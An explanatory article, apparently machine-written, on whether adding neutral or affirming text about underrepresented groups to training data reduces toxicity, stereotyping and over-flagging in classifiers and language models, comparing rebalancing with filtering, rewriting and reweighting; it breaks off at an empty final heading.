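# Adding supportive text from underrepresented communities to toxic training data, and whether it reduces bias

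## What the proposal is and why adding text might change a model

Language models and toxicity classifiers (programs that score how rude, hateful or threatening a passage is) learn from human writing, and much of the writing about some social groups comes from people who dislike them. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company that builds tools for moderating online comments, encountered this problem early, when its classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) explained in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that the word "gay" appeared so often in the toxic comments of the training data that the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. The engineers kept the toxic comments and added harmless sentences containing the word.

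Rebalancing changes the proportions of a training set by adding text while leaving the hostile text in place. In 2018, Google launched a more ambitious version, Project Respect, which asked LGBTIQ+ people and their supporters for positive statements to use as training data. The announcement, *Fairness matters*, gives the example "I'm gay and I'm proud to be out". In *3 ways to help mitigate bias toward LGBTQ+ people*, Hutchinson (2019) advised more generally adding positive examples of identity terms, the words that name social groups, wherever a group is underrepresented. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise describes data augmentation as adding examples about "underrepresented or misrepresented social groups".

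### How a model picks up hostility toward a group

A language model learns by predicting words. Training software hides a word, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the hidden word gets a slightly higher probability next time. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true or fair. If a group's detractors wrote most of the sentences that name it, the model learns to predict the words they use around the group's name.

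An invented count shows the effect. Take a million sentences, of which 1,000 name a certain group and 1,000 contain the word "sinful". If the two words had nothing to do with each other, about one sentence would contain both. Suppose that twenty do. The ratio of 20 to 1 measures how strongly the text ties the words together, and its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

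Adding 1,000 sentences that name the group without the word "sinful" leaves all twenty hostile sentences in the data. But chance alone would now put the two words together in about two sentences, so the ratio drops from 20 to 10. The share of the group's sentences that contain "sinful" also drops, from 2% to 1%.

Real models do follow such counts. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, two small models whose training text and snapshots from many points in training are public. For each pair of a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped sentence, they used PMI to calculate how far the model's training text favored the stereotyped wording, and compared that with the model's preference. The two were not positively correlated at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onward they consistently were, in both models and on both sets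 of test sentences. In OLMo 2 1B, the stereotyping score rose most sharply within roughly the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills, and then leveled off.

A correlation of this kind does not prove that changing the counts would change the model. In the same work, Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their mix of training data, and found broadly similar patterns of bias in all of them. The bias score also did not change steadily as one corpus replaced another. Models trained on only one corpus or the other chose the stereotyped sentence 61.0% and 61.9% of the time. When the second corpus made up a quarter, half and three quarters of the mix, the figures were 61.8%, 61.4% and 63.5%. The rise at three quarters is small (in a smaller model, changing only the random seed moved this score by a standard deviation of 0.84 points),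 and none of the mixes was designed to add text about a particular group. Still, real training is less straightforward than the million-sentence example.

Toxicity classifiers learn differently from language models. Each comment in a classifier's training set is labeled toxic or non-toxic, so adding "I am a gay man" with the label "non-toxic" directly contradicts the shortcut the classifier had learned. A language model in pretraining gets the sentence without a label. It can learn that such sentences exist, but nothing marks them as better than the insults. Success with a classifier is therefore only weak evidence that the same approach would work on a language model.

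### What the added text should cure

People have offered rebalancing as a cure for several faults, which can occur separately.

Toxic output is rude, hateful or threatening text that a model writes. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue thousands of sentence openings from the web 25 times each. Even when the opening was harmless, there was a 48% chance that at least one of the 25 continuations would count as toxic.

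Stereotyped output can be polite. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) lists stereotyping separately from toxicity and defines it as negative, generally fixed abstractions about a group, such as the association of "Muslim" with "terrorist". Related biases are even less overt. In *Busting Anti-Queer Bias in Text Prediction* (Goodwin, 2022), the researcher Katy Felkner gives the example of a model that, across many contexts, assigns a higher probability to "James held hands with Mary" than to "James held hands with Tom", though neither sentence contains an insult.

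Jigsaw's classifier over-flagged, meaning it treated harmless mentions of a group as toxic, and commercial products still do this. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five moderation services and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged replies to hate speech and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use themselves, but missed hate speech in coded language.

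Newer systems have not solved the problem. Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective API, will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and platforms are turning to language models instead. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models on 300 posts containing slurs, labeled by members of the communities concerned. None reliably matched the community members' labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

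Over-flagging also distorts measurements of toxic output. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API to decide which continuations were toxic, and they acknowledged that such tools overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities. If the classifier is bad enough, a language model that starts writing more friendly sentences about gay people could appear to have become more toxic.

### What kind of text to add

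Neutral mentions name a group without expressing a view of it, as an encyclopedia article about a deaf architect would. In the PMI arithmetic above, neutral text dilutes the association between the group's name and the insults by adding uses of the name in unrelated contexts.

Affirming text describes the group respectfully or from its own point of view, like the statements that Project Respect collected. It also dilutes the hostile text, and it adds new associations, such as "proud" or "happy", that can offset the hostile ones. However, it can create a skew toward flattering descriptions of the group.

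Replies to hate speech, which researchers call counter-speech, are a harder case because people who write them often repeat the words they reject. The sentence "gay people are not sinful" defends the group but also puts "gay" near "sinful", which strengthens the association between the two words if a model learns only from co-occurrence. The same sentence is useful to a classifier trained on labeled comments, because it shows that hostile vocabulary can occur in a harmless comment. Whether a language model benefits depends on how well it handles negation and the surrounding argument, which can't be determined from word counts.

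Either members of a group or outsiders can write any of these. A newspaper and the group's own members can both write about the group respectfully, but they will choose different words and subjects.

Another objection, this one of principle, is that affirming text does not make the training data a more accurate sample of the web. Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell (2019) acknowledge in *Interpreting Social Respect* that Project Respect's statements have, by design, a "radically different distribution" from ordinary online language. They contrast a descriptive approach, which reproduces the patterns already in the data, with a normative one, which adds data to express values its makers think ought to hold. Someone who wants a model to mirror the web will see affirming text as distortion. The usual answer is that the web was never a fair sample of what people think or of who they are, and that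 using it unchanged is also a choice. But this leaves open how much text to add and who should decide.

### Stages of training and types of model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge and varied corpus. Fine-tuning comes last and uses a far smaller dataset, usually on a narrower subject. Midtraining comes between the two. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for a stage that mixes specialized text with general text. The general text distinguishes midtraining from switching the model entirely to new material.

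Developers can add supportive text at any of these stages. A few million sentences would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus but could make up an entire fine-tuning set. But fine-tuning starts from a model that has already formed its associations.

Fine-tuning can mean continuing a model's original prediction task on new text, rather than teaching it to follow instructions or answer questions. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on tweets and news articles about LGBTQ+ subjects, and used this method for most of them.

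That task comes in two main forms. A masked model, such as BERT, fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, as in "The nurse put on ___ coat." An autoregressive model, such as those in the GPT series, predicts the next word using only the words before it. Autoregressive models are the ones that write fluent text, but many early experiments on bias used masked models.

### The sentence-pair score

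Much of the evidence on stereotyped output comes from one kind of score. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) built *CrowS-Pairs*, a test made of pairs of sentences that differ only in the words identifying the group. WinoQueer applies the method to stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people reported in a survey. One of its pairs is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful".

It would be misleading to compare the raw probabilities of the two sentences, since "LGBTQ" and "heterosexual" may differ in how common they are. The test therefore takes the group word as given and asks how well the model predicts the words that both sentences share, here "people", "are" and "sinful". For a masked model, the score of a sentence is

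score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all the other words in S)

where each uᵢ is one of the shared words, hidden in its turn. Felkner and colleagues adapted the formula to autoregressive models by using only the words to the left of uᵢ.

Suppose a model gives "people" and "are" the same probabilities in "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful", but gives "sinful" a probability of 0.002 in the first sentence and 0.0005 in the second. The first sentence, which is the stereotyped version, scores higher. If the stereotyped version scores higher in 13 of 20 pairs, the model's score is 65.

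A score of 50 is neutral because a model with no consistent lean would favor each version about half the time. A score of zero would be no better, because it would mean that the model attached every stereotype to the majority group instead. On the original CrowS-Pairs test, three widely used masked models scored between 60.5 and 67.0.

The score counts a slight preference the same as an overwhelming one, so a model could reach 50 with strong prejudices that happen to cancel out. Nangia and colleagues recognized this and suggested that an unbiased model should also show gaps close to zero within the pairs. The score also does not assess any text that the model writes, so a better score does not show that the model has become less toxic.

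### The main doubt

Adding supportive text leaves the hostile text in the training data. A language model predicts words from their context, and it can learn both how a community talks about itself and how its detractors talk about it. It may then write like the community after a friendly prompt but like the detractors after a hostile one.

Gehman and colleagues found something close to this when they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text, though that text was general and not about any particular group. The figures are the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts.

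| Opening given to the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 9% |
| Harmless | 48% | 23% |
| Toxic | 88% | 59% |

The drops are similar in percentage points, but toxic text became fairly rare only when the model had no opening to continue. After a toxic opening, the model still produced it more than half the time. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies with the compatible finding that later training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it.

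How much this counts against rebalancing depends on how the model is used. A writing assistant mostly handles ordinary requests, so changing its default associations would help many people even if a determined user could still bring out the old ones. A moderation system has to recognize hostile language, so losing what it learned about that language would be a defect. The doubt is most serious for a model that the public can prompt freely.

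For any of these uses, researchers have to show that the fault shrank and that the content of the added text was responsible, because further training on almost anything can shift a model's scores. The standard check is a control run, which repeats the training with the same amount of ordinary text. Because every group's name shares a vocabulary with the others, researchers also need to test whether the correction went past neutral, whether the model now treats other groups differently, and whether it still does its ordinary work as well as before.

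## Removing hostile text or adding supportive text

Before collecting supportive text, a developer has to decide what to do with the hostile text already in the corpus. Deleting it is common, but outsiders often can't tell how a company does it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and sorted their filtering methods into eight kinds. Some of the reports, including those on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't describe any filtering method.

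### How filters choose what to delete

The simplest filter deletes every document that contains a word from a list, regardless of how the word is used. A toxicity classifier instead gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer deletes everything above a chosen threshold. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which compares several ways of making models less toxic, used a threshold of 0.25 and replaced the deleted examples with clean text.

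The proportion of text a toxicity filter removes depends heavily on its threshold. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API to filter C4, a large public corpus of English web pages. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The score is the estimated probability that a text is toxic, not a measure of how toxic it is, so a threshold of 0.05 removes even text that the classifier rates as very probably harmless. Such classifiers often give text a higher score because it names a group, so the filter is especially likely to remove harmless text about that group.

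Filtering can raise the share of sentences about a group that are hostile. In the previous section's invented example, 20 of the 1,000 sentences naming a group contained "sinful". Suppose a word list deletes 300 of the other 980 sentences but misses all 20, because a sentence like "LGBTQ people are sinful" contains no obscenity. The share containing "sinful" then rises from 2% to 2.9% (20 of 700). Filtering lowers that share only if it deletes the hostile sentences at a higher rate than the rest.

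### What a word list removed from C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured such losses in C4 itself. The corpus's makers had deleted every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Comparing C4 with a version that skipped this step showed that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. These were 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

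Only 31% of a sample of 100,000 removed documents fell into largely sexual topics. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned racial or ethnic groups. In a small sample of removed pages, researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the pages in this small sample were the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but the list also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage and dating.

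The losses by dialect were larger. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the documents left in C4 were in African American English. The dialect labels are rough because they came from a statistical model of tweets and census data, but labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain the nearly sevenfold gap between African American and White-aligned English. Some of the listed words are slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed.

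This list still has the same fault. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran it and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions. A list of slurs flagged slightly fewer of the sentences with transgender mentions, 3.5% against 5.7%, because it contained no vocabulary specific to transgender people. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Both were students, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure isn't an error rate for the whole web. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning.

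Filters differ in which groups they affect most. In the earlier survey's tests, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A filter that kept only pages resembling a reference corpus removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men. A developer who checks only the toxicity filter could therefore overlook a larger loss from another filter. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open corpora.

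### What detoxification did to minority language

Missing text matters if it makes the model worse at handling the group's language. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this on a version of GPT-2 with four methods:

- further training on non-toxic comments
- PPLM, in which a toxicity classifier adjusts the model's internal state as it writes
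- GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text
- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic

None of the four deletes anything from the pretraining corpus, but all of them depend on comments that people had labeled toxic or non-toxic, so they share a source of error with classifier-based filters.

The researchers measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on harmless tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets mentioning minorities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as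 high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As the researchers strengthened GeDi, that ratio rose to almost 400.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 openings in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they hurt writing quality more after openings in African American English, especially how well the text stayed on topic. Xu and colleagues traced this to the toxicity labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so the examples labeled "non-toxic" contain too little African American English and too little text about minorities.

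Welbl and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment in which they trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the filtered versions of C4. Filtering made the models worse at predicting text overall, and disproportionately worse at predicting text by and about marginalized groups.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

Toxic text can also help to reduce toxic output. Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, trained a copy of GPT-2 further on the most toxic documents in a web corpus and used it as a warning signal. For each possible next word, let p be the probability from the model they wanted to detoxify and q the probability from the toxic copy. If q is larger, they multiplied p by

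e^(100 × (p − q))

If a word has p = 0.02 and q = 0.05, its probability is multiplied by e^(−3), which reduces it to about a twentieth of its original value. Words that the toxic copy does not make more likely keep their probabilities.

Using the toxic copy lowered the share of toxic continuations from 38.9% to 29.5% on 1,225 openings chosen because they tend to elicit toxic text. Further training on the least toxic 5% of documents, without the toxic copy, lowered it to 11.2%, and the two methods together lowered it to 5.75%. Most of the reduction came from the clean text. The toxic text also helped, but only the copy was trained on it.

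Li and colleagues went further and added toxic text to the pretraining data. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's data. The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic after pretraining. The most effective was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. Another was preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups.

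| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

With the 4chan posts, the untreated model was more toxic and every treated model was less toxic. Steering worked best with 10% 4chan posts and less well at higher proportions. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, which makes toxicity hard to suppress without affecting them. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than from that of the model trained only on C4.

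The weak-steering result is the most persuasive because weak steering barely worsened ordinary prediction. Strong steering worsened it considerably, and more so in the model trained on 4chan text. The models were small, and Perspective API supplied the toxicity scores. The experiment also did not measure stereotypes, so it supports leaving hostile text in the data only as a way to control toxic output later.

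### The case for removal

A model can still draw on any text left in its training corpus. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 remained prone to continuing toxic openings with toxic text even after further training, and they asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" what it learned in pretraining.

Welbl and colleagues ran the same test on models trained without the filtered-out documents. Without the classifier filter, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts after a toxic opening was 87%. With the filter set at three increasingly strict thresholds, it fell to 63%, 56% and 41%. After harmless openings, it fell from 44% to 17% under the strictest threshold, which removed 78% of the documents. Only the two stricter thresholds gave a lower figure than the 59% that Gehman and colleagues reached by training GPT-2 further, though the comparison is loose because the models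 differ. Perspective API was used both to select the documents and to score the output, which favors filtering. Human raters confirmed that the detoxified models were less toxic, but they often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that some of the models' output still received.

The effects of removing hostile text may also last longer than those of adding supportive text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a conventionally pretrained model that had learned to refuse harmful requests on school mathematics. The rate at which it complied with such requests nearly quadrupled, even though the mathematics contained nothing harmful. The effect of supportive text added late in training might wear off in the same way, whereas a model can't revert to patterns in text it was never trained on.

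### Rewriting and labeling harmful text

However, deletion alone did badly in the same work. Maini and colleagues scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
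| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and tag-based decoding | about 8% |

The rewriting kept the facts and added context. One web page contained little more than a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and how they related to racism. For the most harmful text, the researchers generated dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request, and articles explaining why such requests are wrong. The warning tag is a special marker scattered through harmful passages. As the model generates text, the software discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The tags had to be present in pretraining, since adding them only during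 fine-tuning left the success rate at about 30%.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) again found that the model trained only on safe text was less safe before instruction tuning than the models that received the rewritten text and refusals at some point. Both studies measured compliance with harmful requests. A model could refuse to help with fraud and still stereotype a minority, so neither result shows that deleting abuse makes a model more prejudiced.

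Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model rewrite hateful statements about social groups, using a second model trained on the original statements to identify words to avoid. They chose among the candidate rewrites by weighting low toxicity and similarity to the original equally. After fine-tuning on the rewritten text, the chance that GPT2-XL would produce something toxic in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 18%, compared with 42% for the best existing methods they tested. The output was less fluent, and its word pairs were about half as varied. Simply prompting the model to rewrite the statements lowered the chance only to 48%, although *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable general model needs no specialized help.

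The selection rule favors rewrites that stay close to a hateful original. If a sentence calls a group criminal and adds an insult, a faithful rewrite may drop the insult but keep the accusation. The same toxicity classifier helped choose the rewrites and scored the final model, so politely worded prejudice could go undetected both times. The lynching example avoids this problem because the rewriter changed the framing as well as the words.

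### Matching the method to the fault

Whether to remove hostile text to reduce toxic output depends on what happens after pretraining. Someone who publishes a model for others to run without safeguards has good reason to remove or rewrite the worst abuse, because the untreated 4chan model was more toxic. A company that controls how its model runs can keep some of the abuse, preferably labeled, and suppress toxic output later. None of these experiments tested whether supportive text about a group lowers toxic output.

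Adding supportive text addresses stereotyped output better than removing hostile text does, because stereotypes are often polite enough to pass a toxicity filter, and the same filter may delete harmless sentences that would have diluted them. The case for adding text is even clearer when a classifier flags too much harmless text, since it still needs toxic examples to train on. Toxicity detection in Li and colleagues' models also improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts rose.

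When a model handles a group's dialect or concerns poorly, its developer needs to both remove hostile text and add supportive text, starting by fixing the filter. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing how often a filter flags each group and consulting the people affected. The developer can then delete or rewrite explicit abuse and restore pages the filter wrongly removed. Those pages are also an inexpensive first source of supportive text, since community members may have written some of them.

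## Measuring the imbalance and working out how much to add

Developers can recover some of the missing text from pages that a filter wrongly removed, but they still have to know how much is missing. This is easiest to work out for toxicity classifiers, because people have already labeled every comment in the training set, so anyone can count the hostile and harmless mentions of a group. The method began with Jigsaw's classifier, which gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

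### Counting the hostile mentions

Dixon and colleagues trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked about 9.6% of the comments as toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The team wrote a list of 51 identity terms by hand and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. "Feminist" was equally common in both, and "heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

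The choice of terms determines which groups are counted, and a list of 51 terms leaves out most groups. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) compiled 15,123 terms and variants for race, nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender and sexual orientation. The matching method also affects the count. When their software searched a set of news-site comments for strings of letters, including inside longer words, it produced 24,665 false matches for race, nationality and ethnicity. Matching only whole words cut that to 4,523. Whole-word matching can still miscount terms with more than one meaning, such as "black", which is also a color.

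Twitter researchers Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) started from the classifier's mistakes instead. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, they trained a simple model to predict from a tweet's words whether Twitter's abuse classifier had wrongly flagged it, then read through the 350 words that best predicted an error. Many were identity terms, but the list also included reclaimed slurs, names of countries such as Ethiopia, and the words "racist" and "privileged", which people often use when objecting to prejudice. A handwritten list of identity terms would have missed most of these other words.

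### The amount to add

Suppose that n comments contain a term, that h of them are toxic, and that the developer wants the toxic share to be t. After adding a harmless passages that contain the term, the toxic share is h / (n + a). Setting this equal to t and solving for a gives

a = h/t − n

Of the 127,820 comments, 9.6% were toxic, or about 12,270. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments, or about 368, and in 0.5% of all comments, or about 639. So about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Lowering that to the overall rate of 9.6% would require adding about 3,200 harmless passages containing the word (368/0.096 − 639).

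Dixon and colleagues aimed to lower the toxic share of comments containing a given word to the overall rate of toxicity, at which point the word gives no clue about whether a comment is toxic. In terms of pointwise mutual information, the ratio for "gay" and the label "toxic" falls from 6 to 1, and its logarithm falls to zero. A lower target would make the word a sign that a comment is not toxic. It would also require far more added text, about 6,700 passages for a toxic share of 5% and about 36,000 for 1%.

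When the target is the overall rate, the formula simplifies to the total number of comments multiplied by the difference between the term's two frequencies. The table applies this to some of the published figures.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Passages to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 3,200 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 770 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 310 |
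| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 130 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 80 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | none |

These amounts are rough because the published frequencies are rounded. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) counted comments in the full dataset, including the fifth or so that Jigsaw had set aside for testing. They found that 868 comments contained "gay" and that 57.4% of those were toxic. Scaling this count down to the training portion gives about 3,460 passages, reasonably close to the estimate of 3,200. But the same calculation for "homosexual" gives about 420 passages instead of 770. For rarer terms, a developer should work from raw counts.

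Adding the right number of passages can still fail to correct the imbalance if they are all long. Toxic comments tend to be short, and the type of neural network that Jigsaw used is sensitive to length, so it could learn to treat "gay" as harmless in long passages but still flag it in short ones. The team therefore sorted comments by length and balanced each group separately. In a hypothetical split, 300 of 400 short comments containing "gay" are toxic, as are 68 of 239 long ones. Reaching the same 9.6% target in both groups would take about 2,725 added passages for the short group and about 470 for the long group.

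### What the added text changed

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages in total, equal to 3.6% of the original training set. They took them from Wikipedia articles because harmless comments containing these terms were scarce. They assumed that published articles were not toxic, and people who labeled 1,000 of the passages found 99.5% harmless. The experiment that started this line of work therefore used neutral encyclopedia prose, not text chosen because it affirmed a group or because members of the group had written it.

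The researchers trained three versions of the classifier, ten times each: one on the original comments, one with the targeted passages, and a control with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They tested all three on 31,866 ordinary comments and on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of which were toxic. They made the artificial sentences by inserting each identity term into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]".

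One of their measures is the false-positive equality difference. A false positive is a harmless sentence that the classifier flags as toxic. For each term, the researchers took the false-positive rate on sentences containing it, found how far this was from the rate on all the artificial sentences, and added up the gaps:

Σ | false-positive rate for the term − overall false-positive rate |

A lower total means more equal treatment. The false-negative version applies the same calculation to toxic sentences that the classifier misses. The other main measure, AUC, is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

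| Training data | Total false-positive gap | Total false-negative gap | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random text | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With targeted text | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The targeted text reduced the false-positive gaps by 29%, while the same amount of random encyclopedia text slightly increased them. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. The classifier also didn't miss more abuse of particular groups, which is a risk when all the new examples are harmless.

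The totals look too large, since about 50 gaps of at most 1 each can't add up to 74. Zhang and colleagues list the same results as 7.413 and 5.294, which suggests the original figures are sums over the ten training runs. If so, the average term's false-positive rate was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the correction and just over 10 points away after it. Most of the inequality remained. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a classifier that gives every sentence the same label would score a perfect zero on these measures, so AUC has to be reported with them.

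### Whether the new text or the new proportions did the work

The control run rules out the possibility that any extra text would have helped. It doesn't show that new text was necessary. Zhang and colleagues added nothing and instead changed how much each existing comment counted in training. Each comment's weight was

share of all comments with its label / share of comments with the same term and a similar length that have its label

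Ignoring length, a harmless comment containing "gay" would get a weight of about 2.1, and a toxic one a weight of about one-sixth. On the Wikipedia comments, the weighting lowered the false-positive difference from 7.413 to 4.798, slightly better than the 5.294 from adding passages. AUC on ordinary comments was 0.956, compared with 0.959 with the added passages.

A repeat of the comparison used 1.8 million comments from news sites. Adding 15,249 Wikipedia talk-page comments cut the false-positive difference from 3.088 to 0.180, and reweighting cut it to 0.085. Neither method significantly changed the false-negative difference.

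For a classifier, much of the benefit seems to come from breaking the statistical link between a word and a label, and the content of the added passages may matter little. Reweighting also takes fewer resources, but it can only amplify comments that already exist. According to the published frequencies, only about 26 of the 127,820 comments contained "transgender". Giving those comments more weight can't teach a classifier the many other ways people use the word.

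### How the correction held up in use

Jigsaw used the method in Perspective API. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the first version of the API's toxicity classifier with the sixth, which was trained with the added text. The comparison uses a variant of AUC that measures how often the classifier scores a toxic sentence without a given term higher than a harmless sentence with it. On the artificial sentences, this rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". The first version therefore scored harmless sentences containing "homosexual" above toxic sentences about other groups more often than not.

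Another of their measures, which compared only harmless sentences, barely changed. Sentences containing "gay" scored higher than the rest about 98% of the time in the first version and 97% in the sixth. The correction had lowered the scores of harmless sentences about gay people below those of most insults, but not below those of most other harmless sentences. A website that removes comments above a high threshold would see a large improvement, but one that sends the highest-scoring comments to moderators first would still send harmless comments about gay people ahead of other harmless ones.

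On real comments, the improvement appeared mainly in those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most text. Across comments of all lengths, the first and sixth versions of the classifier differed much less. Scores did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no text. This suggests that the correction works only for the terms and lengths it covers. The comparison is weaker evidence than the original experiment because it had no control version and the classifier may have changed in other ways between the two versions.

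Twitter's results were less encouraging. The company used a classifier to choose which borderline tweets to keep out of recommendations. Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 tweets to its training set of roughly 515,000. For each keyword, they randomly sampled half as many tweets as they already had non-abusive examples. The gap between the best- and worst-treated keywords, on the same variant of AUC, narrowed from 0.317 to 0.264, while overall AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.961. But some keywords improved and others got worse.

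Twitter may have added too little text. If Jigsaw had followed Twitter's rule for "gay", it would have added only about 135 passages, and the toxic share would have fallen from 58% to about 48%. Twitter's sample also included nearly 8,000 abusive tweets, which weakened the correction further. However, Yee and colleagues found no link between a keyword's improvement and the amount of text added, the growth of its data or its share of abusive examples, so word counts alone do not explain their results.

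Klu and Sethi repeated the Jigsaw experiment on the news-site comments, using their much longer list of terms to choose Wikipedia passages. This made toxicity rates in the data and performance across groups more even, but lowered overall performance. Of the methods they tried, adding copies of comments with the identity terms swapped gave the highest AUC and the most equal results.

### Replies to hate speech as training data

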